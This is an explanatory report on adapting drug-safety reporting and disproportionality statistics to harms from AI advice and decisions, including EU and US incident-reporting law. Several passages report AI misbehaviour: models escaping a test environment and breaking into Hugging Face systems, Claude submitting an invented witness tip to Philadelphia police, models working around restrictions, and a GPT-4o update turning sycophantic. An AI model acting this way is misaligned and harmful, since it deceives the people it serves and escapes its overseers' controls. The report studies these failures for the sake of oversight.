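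Drug safety researchers call a rise in reports of a newly publicised harm the notoriety effect. *Comprehensive Analysis of Gastrointestinal Injury Induced by Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* also describes the spillover effect, in which attention to one drug increases reports about similar ones, and the Weber effect, in which reports climb just after a drug's launch and then decline. So a fall in reports a few years after launch is poor evidence that a drug has become safer. Spillover is hard to prove. For example, reports about celecoxib rose slightly when Merck withdrew rofecoxib, but so did the number of people taking celecoxib.

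### What reports have caught

Despite these failures, reports have led to the removal of hundreds of medicines. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, looked for the strongest evidence available before each withdrawal between 1953 and 2013. For 330 of the 462 products (71%), the strongest evidence was case reports, which are accounts of individual patients. The share fell from 85% for products launched in the 1950s to 35% for those launched between 2000 and 2008, although the last group had only 26 products.

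Withdrawal was usually slow. The median time from launch to the first withdrawal in any country was 18 years, or 10 years for products launched after 1960. For the later products, the first published report of the harm typically appeared four years after launch, and the first withdrawal came three years after the report. (Medians don't add up as averages do, which is why four and three don't make ten.)

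Drugs were not always withdrawn quickly, even after reported deaths. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (2015) examined 95 drugs withdrawn at least partly because of deaths. Case reports were the evidence for 83% of these withdrawals. Of the 81 drugs launched after 1950, 31 left the market within a year of the first reported death, but 38 stayed for more than two years. Countries also responded differently to the same drug. The first recorded death from the painkiller metamizole was in 1952. Norway and Sweden withdrew it in 1974, Sweden allowed it back in 1995 and withdrew it again in 1999, and other countries kept it on sale with a new label.

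European regulators now seldom rely on reports alone. Lane, in *Understanding the evidence used in drug product withdrawals*, counted 35 withdrawals between 1999 and 2016. Reports or published cases supported 91% of them. This share is higher than in the review of 462 products because Lane counted every kind of evidence regulators cited, not only the strongest. Observational studies, which follow patients in ordinary care, supported 17% of withdrawals in 1999–2001 and 80% in 2012–2016. Regulators elsewhere often have less evidence. *Characterization of the safety notes of pharmaceutical products* found that about 40% of official drug safety notices in Peru and Chile rested on spontaneous reports alone, though most notices led to milder steps than withdrawal, such as label changes.

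These studies count only harms that somebody detected. If a drug slightly raised the rate of heart attacks and nobody noticed, it would still be on sale and would not appear among the 462. The 71% therefore shows how much regulators have depended on reports, but not what proportion of dangerous drugs the reports uncovered.

### When reporting works

A reporting system can miss nine cases in ten and still detect a rare harm. Suppose a million people take a drug for a year and the drug causes toxic epidermal necrolysis in 100 of them, when only about one would otherwise have had it. If doctors report a tenth of the cases, the regulator receives ten reports when it would normally expect none.

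Now suppose another drug causes 1,000 heart attacks among a million older patients, who would have had 10,000 without it. If doctors report 1% of these heart attacks, the regulator receives 110 reports instead of 100. The second drug has harmed ten times as many people as the first, but a difference of ten reports could easily be chance.

Harms that develop slowly are also harder to catch. *Post-marketing withdrawal of anti-obesity medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* found that the first report typically came 5.5 years after launch for heart damage and 15 years after launch for drug abuse. Abuse develops gradually and people may not want to report their own, which may explain part of the difference, but the drugs also differed in other ways.

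Voluntary reporting therefore works best when a harm is sudden, rare, visible to the victim and plausibly linked to the product. A family estrangement that follows a chatbot's advice may be sudden, but estrangements are not rare, and it is hard to trace one to a chatbot.

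## Reports about AI systems: user feedback, incident databases and legal duties

No regulator appears to run a counterpart of the Yellow Card for AI moral judgments. Users can press a feedback button, journalists can publicise a case that then enters a public database, and a few laws oblige developers to report serious incidents. Three invented cases help to show what each of these channels would miss:

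- In the brother case, a chatbot takes the user's side in a family quarrel and advises cutting contact.
- In the care-home case, a chatbot tells a grieving woman that she was selfish to put her mother in a home and is to blame for her death.
- In the transplant case, a hospital's algorithm ranks patients from one ethnic group below equally sick patients from others.

### Feedback buttons

Chatbots usually show a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button under each answer. When a user presses one, the developer can link the rating to the conversation, its date and the model version. Drug investigators seldom have such good records. The developer also knows how many conversations took place, so it can calculate how often users give each rating.

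However, the button mostly measures whether the user liked the answer. The woman in the care-home case might well press thumbs-down because the verdict hurts immediately, but someone who already blames herself might accept it. The user in the brother case has just heard that the quarrel was someone else's fault, so has no reason to complain. Flattery tends to get good ratings, as it did in Cheng and colleagues' experiments.

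Suppose that 2% of users who dislike an answer press thumbs-down, and 0.1% of those who like it also do so, perhaps by mistake. A chatbot advises 10,000 users to cut off a relative without asking for the relative's side, and 90% of them like the answer. It asks another 10,000 users some awkward questions before advising them, and only half of them like this response. The hasty advice gets about 29 complaints and the careful advice about 105. A developer who judged the answers by complaints would choose the hasty advice.

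Something similar contributed to the sycophancy of the April 2025 GPT-4o update. OpenAI said afterwards that it had added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Training a model on such ratings may reduce complaints while making its advice worse.

Another weakness is that the button appears within seconds of the answer, while an estrangement may take a year to look like a mistake. The brother has no button to press, and neither do the patients whom the hospital's algorithm ranked. Developers could learn more by asking a random sample of users a month later what they did and how it turned out. They could also add a complaint category such as "took my side without asking enough", but only users who already doubted the answer would choose it.

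### Collections built from the news

Several organisations collect AI incidents in public databases. The stated rationale for the AI Incident Database is that aviation became safe partly because the industry archived and studied its accidents, and that without a shared record of failures, companies keep repeating one another's mistakes. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents Monitor. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, the monitor uses a machine learning model to find news reports of AI incidents and compile information about how much harm they did.

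The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (2025), a research group at Georgetown University, notes that the few independent databases rely mainly on news and other published accounts. They therefore mostly contain the kinds of cases editors look for, which involve deaths, lawsuits or famous companies. The care-home case would probably reach a newspaper only if the woman harmed herself or sued. The transplant case could reach one if researchers obtained the hospital's records and compared the groups, as in the 2019 study of racial bias in a US health risk score. Hardly any editor would print the brother case, since it involves only two middle-aged siblings who have stopped speaking.

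Counts from these databases are hard to interpret for the same reasons as counts of drug reports. One widely covered lawsuit may prompt reporters to look for similar stories, much as publicity about Vioxx prompted more reports of heart attacks. Entries may also increase because more people use chatbots. Many outlets may cover a single event, so a database that counted articles would overcount incidents.

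The databases also have no common definition of what to collect. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus on the meaning of an AI "incident" as of July 2025. Its working definition covers events that caused harm and near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. Under that definition, the chatbot's advice in the brother case might be an incident even if the user ignored it.

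News collections are still useful for showing that a kind of failure can happen. A developer who reads about one cruel verdict can write test conversations to see how often its own model gives similar ones. But news reports cannot show that cruel verdicts are becoming more common.

### What developers must report in Europe

Laws could bring out cases that neither users nor journalists would notice, because they require companies to report on themselves. The EU's AI Act has the broadest definition of what to report. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

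- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Article 72 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to a national authority and investigate them. The provider must inform the authority before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the cause. This rule is especially valuable for AI because a developer can replace a model version in minutes.

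High-risk uses include scoring exams, sorting job applications and deciding who gets a loan, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. General-purpose models, such as those behind the leading chatbots, are covered by a separate reporting duty under Article 55 if the law classes them as posing a systemic risk. The table compares these duties with those in California and New York.

| Duty | Who must report | Deadline after learning of the incident | Applies from |
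|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or disruption of critical infrastructure | December 2, 2027, for listed uses such as hiring; August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Without undue delay | August 2, 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
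| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours | January 1, 2027 |

Article 73's reporting duty was due to start in August 2026 when the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) appeared. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, then postponed much of the law on high-risk systems. The consolidated text of *Article 113* shows that the delay covers three sections of Chapter III. Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, so they are not postponed by name, and the Act's general start date is still August 2, 2026. But the two articles concern only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, accordingly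 gives the later dates for incident reporting. The Commission has until September 2, 2027, to publish guidance on the monitoring plans that Article 72 requires.

Once these duties apply, the transplant case should be reportable. A transplant algorithm would probably count as high-risk, because it either controls access to a public service or is a medical device. EU law bans racial discrimination in healthcare, so a biased ranking would breach an obligation that protects fundamental rights even if no patient died. Where other EU laws already impose equivalent reporting duties, Article 73 of the AI Act requires reports only of breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, according to the text on SpringLex (2024), a site that reproduces EU legislation. For some systems, the Act will therefore add only reports of unfair treatment to the existing reports of death and injury.

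The provider still has to discover the bias, which appears only when someone compares the ranks of many patients. The definition also covers only unfairness that the law already forbids. EU equality directives prohibit age discrimination at work but not in healthcare, so an algorithm that always put older patients last might not breach any of them, although many people would think it unjust.

The Omnibus applies the high-risk rules to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the new start date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not their design changes. A private hospital could therefore keep using an unchanged algorithm without its provider ever having to file a report.

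Advice about family quarrels is not on the list of high-risk uses, so the brother and care-home cases would be covered by Article 55, if at all. If the woman in the care-home case attempted suicide after reading the verdict, her injury would count as serious harm to health, provided investigators accepted that the verdict had at least indirectly led to it. Months of misery without illness probably would not count. The cruelty of the verdict makes no difference by itself. The brother case would not qualify, because the estrangement breaches no legal right.

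It is also unclear how completely companies report incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, about the incident. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. Uuk also describes an open letter urging the EU to build the capacity to check providers' claims, because the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves.

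Under the AI Act, anyone who thinks that a provider has broken the Act can complain to a national authority. The Omnibus lets the AI Office act on such complaints, inspect a company's premises and order it to keep documents. Bodies that enforce equality law can obtain the documents they need through the national authorities. From December 2027, organisations that use listed high-risk systems to make decisions about people must also tell those people that they are using them. A patient who learns that an algorithm set their place on a list can then at least suspect that the algorithm made a mistake.

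### Catastrophe thresholds in the United States

California and New York set shorter or similar deadlines but far higher thresholds for what must be reported. California's SB 53 requires reports of "critical safety incidents", including a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophe on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. New York's law covers similar dangers. California also lets the public report critical safety incidents, but the same definition applies.

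California's threshold for reporting is high. State officials said that the break-in at Hugging Face did not require a report, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a policy brief by Zaheed Kara of the AI governance research group GovAI. If an AI system can break into another company's computers without triggering the duty to report, bad advice about a brother would not trigger it either. Nor would the transplant algorithm, however biased it was, because SB 53 covers only frontier models and catastrophic harm.

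Federal officials have concentrated instead on control incidents. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes voluntary guidance that three US agencies published in October 2026. The guidance defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and thereby undermines its operator's controls. It would not count a chatbot's cruel answer to a moral question, because the chatbot has stayed within its task.

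Companies also exchange some information privately. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among leading developers to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The agreement covers only risks to national security and public safety, such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks, and it is unclear how the companies use it.

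### A false tip that took eleven weeks to reach the police

Every legal deadline in the table runs from the time the company learns of the incident. An episode from the summer of 2026 shows how long that can take.

On July 18, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, including the Philadelphia police department's page on unsolved murders. The model filled in the page's tip form, beginning "I may have information regarding this case", and claimed to remember someone near the scene who matched the description. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam, and homicide investigators never received it.

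Anthropic found the tip on September 28, told the police on October 7 and published its account two days later. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

The police waited 81 days, and Anthropic noticed nothing for the first 72. The remaining nine days would have met a 15-day reporting deadline. A 72-hour deadline would have cut the total only to 75 days, so faster detection would have helped much more than faster reporting.

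Although the tip was not a moral judgment, it was easier to recognise as a failure than most bad moral advice would be, because nobody disputes that inventing a witness statement about a murder is wrong. Anthropic evidently had a record of what the model had written, since it could quote the tip, but the record was no use until someone examined it. To find cases like the brother's, a developer would have to search for advice that looks reasonable and pleased the user.

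The police could not have reported the problem, because they had no indication that an AI had written the tip. A database built from news reports could not have included it before Anthropic's announcement. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the false tip with other cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form, worked around restrictions or exploited a software flaw. The company says the cases had minimal real-world impact. It withheld the names of the organisations involved, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and gave less detail about each case than it otherwise would have.

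### Proposals for wider reporting

GovAI published its brief in September 2026, before Anthropic disclosed the tip. The brief argues that existing laws do not reliably expose incidents or make the industry learn from them. The public had heard about recent incidents only from AI companies, the companies their agents had broken into, independent researchers and government evaluators. The brief's seven recommendations concern AI agents that misbehave, but most would also suit moral judgments.

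It would extend compulsory reporting to near misses, and to incidents during training, testing and a company's internal use. Near misses in moral advice are practical to report because a developer can recognise one from the transcript, without learning what the user did. If a chatbot tells someone to cut off a brother after hearing one side of one argument, the advice is bad whether or not the user takes it. However, nearly every bad answer could then count as a near miss, so a law would need a narrower test. It could require a report only when a model version repeatedly advises steps that would be hard to reverse, such as leaving a spouse or reporting a colleague to the police, without asking for basic facts.

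GovAI also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. EU law does not require an outside investigation, even for an event like the one at Hugging Face. Independence would matter at least as much for moral failures, because the developer would otherwise judge its own model's verdict by rules it wrote itself.

Two other recommendations are to require developers to preserve specified data and to create more reliable ways to trace an action to the agent that took it. Better tracing might have alerted the Philadelphia police. Preserving conversations about family quarrels is harder to justify than preserving logs of a cyberattack, since users may have deleted those conversations for good reasons. A developer could compromise by keeping only conversations that someone reports or a grader flags, but it would then lose evidence of harms that nobody suspected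 at the time.

The remaining proposals are to pilot safe harbours, which legally protect companies that report early and candidly, and to require developers to plan and carry out repairs and share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* argues more broadly for adverse event reporting, one of its eight principles. If regulators define incidents by the harm done, they do not have to predict every danger. Companies bear costs only when something goes wrong, and the reports may lead them to fix a fault before it causes an expensive failure. The report recommends requiring developers to report incidents, letting users report them voluntarily, and passing the reports to agencies that already have authority over the subject. For example, a complaint about a biased hiring tool could go to the agency that enforces employment law.

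The report also advises starting with a tightly defined set of harms, because overly broad criteria in other fields have made useful reports hard to find among the rest. This is sensible for a new agency with few staff, but it would probably leave out most moral harm at first, because a family estrangement is much harder to define than physical injury or financial loss. The report suggests reviewing the criteria regularly and widening them as evidence accumulates, but evidence is slow to accumulate for harms that the criteria exclude.

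*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* also points out that reporting works best for risks that companies and regulators both want to reduce. A company wants to know if its model leaks passwords, but it has less reason to check whether the model flatters users, since users like flattery and may come back for it. Voluntary reporting by developers will probably be weakest for this kind of harm.

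### Cost, noise and liability

Reviewing reports is expensive. The California report cites an estimate that a US agency will spend billions of dollars over ten years administering mandatory reports of cyber incidents, though it describes the expected benefits as far greater. There could be more reports about moral advice than about cyber incidents. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in late 2025. If one in 100,000 of them had complained each week, reviewing the 8,000 complaints at half an hour each would have taken 100 people working full time.

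AI graders could sort some of the reports, but pre-release tests showed that a grader may force an ambiguous answer into the wrong category, and complaints about moral advice will often be ambiguous. Reviewers could instead read every report of death, injury or discrimination and a random sample of the rest.

More reports would not necessarily mean better information. Some people would complain because a chatbot had disagreed with them about abortion or immigration, and campaigners could organise thousands of such complaints in a day. An agency that discarded them all would be deciding which moral objections count. It would do better to record them separately from reports of something that happened to a particular person. Reporting may also be incomplete even when the law requires it. The California report notes evidence of low compliance with the duty to report reactions to vaccines.

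The objection about liability is harder to answer. Hoefer points out that a candid report may record what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, all of which would help someone suing it. Lawyers might therefore advise a company to write as little as possible, or not to look for problems at all. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* recommends safe harbours that protect developers from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme.

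A broad safe harbour could harm the people it is meant to help. If the woman in the care-home case sued, and the company's report were the only evidence that it had known about cruel answers for months, protecting the report might defeat her claim. A narrower rule could stop her lawyers from using the report but still let them obtain the conversation, the test results and the engineers' messages. It could also deny protection to companies that reported late or hid what they knew.

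Aviation encourages candour in another way. In the US, NASA collects confidential safety reports for the Federal Aviation Administration, so pilots don't have to report their mistakes directly to the authority that can punish them. A research body with no power to fine developers could do the same for AI. The regulator would still need to hear about the most serious cases, so confidential reports could supplement compulsory ones but not replace them.

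### A draft report form

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* lists seven choices that the designers of a reporting system must make: its policy goal, who sends and receives reports, what types of incident count, whether harm must already have occurred, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters can stay anonymous, and what happens after a report. The form below assumes a voluntary scheme for users and other affected people, run by a body independent of developers. That body looks for patterns in the reports and can ask a developer for records.

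The EU's draft template for high-risk systems covers the system's identity, the timeline, the severity of the outcome and the steps taken to limit it, according to AI CERTs, a training company. A report of a moral adverse event needs those details and several more. The right-hand column shows what the form might contain if the user in the brother case regretted the break a year later.

| Field | Who completes it | Entry in the brother case |
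|---|---|---|
| Reporter's role | Reporter | The user |
| Model version, instructions and stored history | Developer | The version in use that evening; the history included two earlier complaints about the brother |
| Dates of the judgment and the harm | Both | The user blocked the brother's number the same evening |
| What the system was asked and what it answered | Developer, with the user's consent | The user asked who was in the wrong; the chatbot called the brother abusive, advised cutting contact and asked nothing about his side |
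| What the person intended beforehand | Reporter | To stop discussing money with him, but not to cut contact |
| What happened, and whether anyone can undo it | Reporter | No contact for a year; a reconciliation may be possible |
| Other possible causes | Reporter | Months of quarrels over their mother's care |
| Who considers the result a harm, and who a benefit | Reporter | The user and the mother consider it a harm; nobody has asked the brother |
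| Suspected unequal treatment | Reporter | None |
| What prompted the report | Reporter | A newspaper article about chatbots and family breakdown |
| Number of similar conversations, and results of reruns | Developer | Pending |

The question about earlier intentions helps investigators judge whether the chatbot caused the user's decision. If the user had already decided to block the brother, the chatbot may only have approved the decision. The question about what prompted the report lets analysts separate unprompted complaints from those that follow a news story or a lawyer's advertisement.

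The reporter's part of the form should fit on one page and ask only questions that a person can answer from memory, because lack of time is among the most common reasons people don't report drug reactions. If the user starts the report from inside the conversation, the developer can fill in its own fields automatically. If the user has deleted the conversation, the body receiving the report should still accept it and mark those fields as missing.

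For the transplant case, the hospital would report the patient's score, the data behind it, the patient's rank and the rule that converted the score into a rank, instead of a conversation. It would also record whether a doctor could overrule the ranking and whether anyone did. A patient who suspects unfair treatment should be able to send the form without knowing any of this.

Reports from people outside the conversation need care. The brother may know only that his sibling mentioned a chatbot, so he could supply a name and a rough date but no transcript. The body could accept his account and privately match it with any report from the user. It should not tell him whether it found a match or show him what the user wrote. If he really is violent, a letter confirming that his sibling had asked a chatbot how to get away from him could put the sibling in danger.

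## Finding a pattern in the reports

A body that collected forms like the one for the brother case would soon have thousands, and its staff would have to decide which to investigate. Counts alone would mislead them, because a popular chatbot attracts more complaints of every kind. Drug regulators, who rarely have a reliable count of how many people took a drug, look for *disproportionality*, which means that one harm makes up a larger share of one product's reports than of other products' reports.

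### The two-by-two table

The calculation needs only four numbers. In this invented example, a public database holds 10,000 complaints about chatbots, 1,000 of them about one new model version. Staff have marked every complaint in which a chatbot condemned an absent person after hearing only one side, as in the brother case.

| | Condemned an absent person | Any other complaint | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
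| New version | 40 (a) | 960 (b) | 1,000 |
| All other versions | 90 (c) | 8,910 (d) | 9,000 |
| Total | 130 | 9,870 | 10,000 |

The *proportional reporting ratio* (PRR) compares the two shares:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)] = 4% / 1% = 4.0

The *reporting odds ratio* (ROR) compares odds instead, setting complaints of this kind against all other complaints:

ROR = (a / b) / (c / d) = (40 / 960) / (90 / 8,910) ≈ 4.1

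The two results are close because complaints of this kind are rare. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 2.8 to 6.0.

A chi-squared test checks whether chance could explain the difference. If complaints of this kind were equally common for every version, the new version would have about 13 of them (1,000 × 130 / 10,000). It has 27 more than that, and each of the other three cells is also 27 away from its expected number. The test squares each gap, divides it by the expected number and adds up the results:

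χ² = 27² × (1/13 + 1/117 + 1/987 + 1/8,883) ≈ 63

Chance alone would produce a value above 4 slightly less than one time in 20, and a value as high as 63 almost never. Because reports come in whole numbers, analysts often apply a small correction, which lowers the value here to 61.

In *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, Evans, Waller and Davis (2001) set the thresholds that many analysts still use: a PRR of at least 2, a chi-squared of at least 4, and at least three cases. The invented example passes all three. Evans and colleagues applied the thresholds to British Yellow Card reports on 15 newly marketed drugs, and 481 drug-reaction pairs passed. Of these, 70% were known side effects, 13% were probably caused by the patients' illnesses, and 17%, or about 80 pairs, needed further evaluation. Staff monitoring chatbots would have a harder job, because no chatbot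 comes with a list of known side effects that would let them set most results aside.

Ratios are unreliable when there are few reports. If a version has one complaint of some kind and the expected number is 0.01, it has 100 times as many as expected, but only because one person complained. The *information component* (IC) reduces this problem by adding a half to both numbers, a step called shrinkage. pvda's *Information component*, a page from the manual of a free statistics package, gives the formula, in which O is the observed number of reports and E the expected number:

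IC = log₂[(O + 0.5) / (E + 0.5)]

For the single complaint, shrinkage cuts the ratio from 100 to about 3. It barely affects the larger example, where 40.5 / 13.5 is 3.0 and the IC is about 1.6. An IC of 0 means that a product has as many reports as expected, 1 means roughly twice as many, and 2 roughly four times as many. Analysts usually look for a 95% interval for the IC that lies entirely above 0. In the larger example, the interval runs from 1.1 to 2.0. With only one or two reports, the interval could never lie entirely above 0.

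### Four times the share is not four times the risk

The PRR of 4.0 describes complaints, so it does not mean that the new version condemns absent people four times as often as other versions do. *Pharmacoepidemiology in chronic diseases*, an editorial on drug safety research, warns that such an estimate "reflects the reporting process as much as the drug itself".

Comparisons of reports with better evidence support this warning. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* (Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja, 2024) describes two. One compared odds ratios from reports with the results of systematic reviews for 125 adverse effects of six drugs, and found only a weak correlation. The other found good agreement with observational studies for 15 reactions, but its researchers had chosen reactions already established well enough for European regulators to act on.

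Publicity can create a high ratio by itself. Suppose a newspaper blamed the new version for breaking up families, and its article tripled complaints of that kind about that version. Without the article, there would have been about 13 such complaints out of 973. The PRR would have been about 1.3 and the chi-squared about 1, both below Evans's thresholds. But if the newspaper had blamed chatbots in general and the article had tripled these complaints for every version, the PRR would have been about 4 with or without it. News coverage distorts the comparison most when it names one product, as it did with Vioxx.

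In *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024) note that recent studies have found that publicity interferes with signal detection less than researchers once thought. They suggest recalculating the ratio for successive periods. If the PRR was already 4 in the weeks before the article appeared, the article cannot explain it. The draft report form would also let staff repeat the calculation using only complaints that no news story had prompted.

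Unrelated complaints can hide a real problem in the same way. If the new version kept crashing and 3,000 more users complained about that, the 40 complaints would be 1% of all complaints about that version instead of 4%. The PRR would fall to 1.0, even though the version's moral advice had not improved.

Disproportionality also can't reveal a fault that every product shares. If all chatbots took the user's side equally often, and users complained about it equally often, each would have a PRR of about 1.

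### When one product hides another

A product with many reports of one harm can make the same harm harder to detect in other products, an effect drug researchers call masking. If the invented database also included an older version with 1,000 complaints, 300 of them about condemning an absent person, the comparison group would have 390 such complaints in 10,000, or 3.9%, and the new version's PRR would drop from 4.0 to 1.0. Staff who suspect masking can remove the older version's reports and recalculate the ratio.

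*Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis* gives an extreme example from the FDA's database. The study examined the death of bone tissue outside the jaw, using 34 control drugs that should have had no link with it. If reports were unbiased, these drugs would have odds ratios of around 1. Their median was 0.16, as if they protected bones, because osteoporosis drugs, steroids and an HIV drug accounted for so many of the reports of bone death. Removing all reports on the osteoporosis and HIV drugs raised the median to 0.38, and removing those on steroids as well raised it to 0.44. These removals took out more than half a million reports but corrected only part of the distortion.

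Masking this severe seems to be unusual. In *Assessing the Extent and Impact of the Masking Effect of Disproportionality Analyses* (2014), Maignen, Hauben and colleagues analysed the EU's database of suspected drug reactions without the product that caused the most masking and found 974 more disproportionate pairs, some of them real side effects. But they concluded that significant masking is rare in large databases and mostly affects events that people seldom report.

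A database of AI complaints would be more vulnerable, at least at first. The EU's drug database covers thousands of substances, so a single one rarely dominates, whereas a few chatbots have most of the users. Vaccine databases had a similar problem during the pandemic. *Signaling COVID-19 Vaccine Adverse Events* (2022) investigated how reports about some vaccines could hide signals about others. Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, analyses vaccines separately because some reactions are over-represented in reports about them. It also warns that small datasets, or those with few products, can produce false alarms about rarer events.

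### Thousands of comparisons

Analysts usually calculate more than one ratio. In an EMA-published evaluation of Yellow Card reporting, about 26,000 reports from patients and health professionals contained 41,001 drug-reaction pairs. With so many pairs to check, some will look suspicious by chance.

An AI developer could easily have as many pairs. If it released a new version every week for a year and sorted complaints into 200 kinds, it would have 10,400 pairs of version and complaint. Many analysts flag a pair when the whole 95% interval for its odds ratio is above 1, which happens by chance for about one pair in 40. Even if all the versions were equally good, the developer could expect about 260 false alarms a year.

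The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance) by the number of tests. *Post-marketing safety concerns with pirfenidone and nintedanib* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) applied it to two lung drugs. The invented example would pass easily even after 10,400 tests, because a chi-squared of 63 is so improbable. However, the correction can discard real problems. A version with five complaints of one kind, when one was expected, would meet Evans's thresholds but fail the corrected test. The correction also doesn't account for publicity, which can produce a very small p-value even when the product has no fault.

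Wang and colleagues also counted a reaction only if four measures of disproportionality all flagged it. This removes some pairs with few reports, but it is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent measures, because all four use the same two-by-two table. If publicity or duplicate reports inflate the number of cases, all four measures are affected.

Most researchers take less care than this. Cutroneo and colleagues cite a review of 92 drug safety studies, most of which did not deal adequately with multiple testing. Long lists of results are common. For example, *Mining the FAERS database reveals new safety signals for 120 mg denosumab* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists 294 disproportionately reported reactions to one dose of a single drug.

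### How many drug signals were later confirmed

Loke and colleagues checked what happened to results like these. They looked for studies published from 2017 to 2021 that used disproportionality to identify new side effects. These studies reported 56 suspected reactions to 24 drugs. As of June 2023, Loke and colleagues had found no study that confirmed any of them. One later study was relevant to a suspected link between antiviral drugs and miscarriage, and it found no association between the drugs and poor birth outcomes.

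The other 55 were not necessarily false alarms, because Loke and colleagues found no proper tests of them, and the most recent had been in print for only about two years. But the result does show how easily such findings accumulate. The FDA's data are free, and online calculators produce a ratio in seconds. Researchers can run hundreds of comparisons and publish the striking ones, while testing even one properly takes far more work.

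Signals that regulators identify themselves lead to action more often. *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (2022) followed 603 potential signals that the FDA identified from its database and made public between 2008 and 2019. By the end of 2021 the agency had resolved 413 of them, and 78% of those had led to regulatory action, nearly always a change to the drug's label.

Regulatory action does not confirm a signal, though. The study looked for published research on a subset of the resolved signals and found some for 57. At least one published study supported the FDA's action for only 17 of those. The agency may have had unpublished evidence for the others, or it may have judged a warning worthwhile while the link was still uncertain.

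EMA publishes figures from an earlier stage of the process. According to its *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026), staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals in 2025, about two-thirds of which came from screening the EU's database. They closed 74% as not valid and sent 33 to the safety committee. National regulators sent another 27. Of the 60 signals the committee received, 26 led to new information for patients and doctors, and 21 were still under assessment at the end of the year.

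The proportions differ so much partly because the studies' counts start at different stages of review. The FDA's 603 were signals it had thought worth publishing, while most of the EMA's 1,201 were pairs that its staff soon dismissed. The EMA reviewed about 36 potential signals for every one it sent to the committee. An AI monitoring body should expect at least as much sifting, since it would start without decades of knowledge about what the products it monitors usually do.

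Much of the sifting is reading. Cutroneo and colleagues call a high ratio a "signal of disproportionate reporting", and treat it as a full signal only after someone has checked that the suspected reaction is new and examined the individual reports. In the invented example, staff would read all 40 complaints. They might find that 25 came from one online campaign, or that in most of the complaints the user had described serious violence, so condemning the absent person was reasonable.

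### What counts as one product

Before calculating any ratio for AI, a monitoring body would have to decide which versions to group together. Drug regulators record products in great detail but look for patterns across broader groups. At the end of 2025, the EU's medicines database had more than 1.4 million entries, because it lists each combination of name, company, country, strength and form separately. The routine screening reports covered 2,799 active substances, because regulators analyse reports on many brands and strengths of the same medicine together.

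Chatbots would need a similar arrangement. If a company updates its model every week, the new version's 1,000 complaints might be spread across 20 weekly versions, with 50 complaints and two cases each. Each version would have a PRR of about 3, but none would reach the minimum of three cases, so staff who checked each version only on its own would miss the problem.

Grouping versions can also hide a problem. Suppose one of the 20 weekly versions is faulty and has eight cases among its 50 complaints, while the other 19 have nine cases in total. The group then has 17 cases in 1,000 complaints and a PRR of 1.7, which is below the threshold, even though the faulty version alone has a PRR of about 16.

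The best solution is to record the exact version on every report and search for patterns at several levels. Staff could look at each weekly version, then at all versions built on the same model, and then at all versions with the same instructions or memory feature. Every extra level adds comparisons and therefore false alarms, so staff should choose the levels before they look at the results.

### Who sorts the complaints

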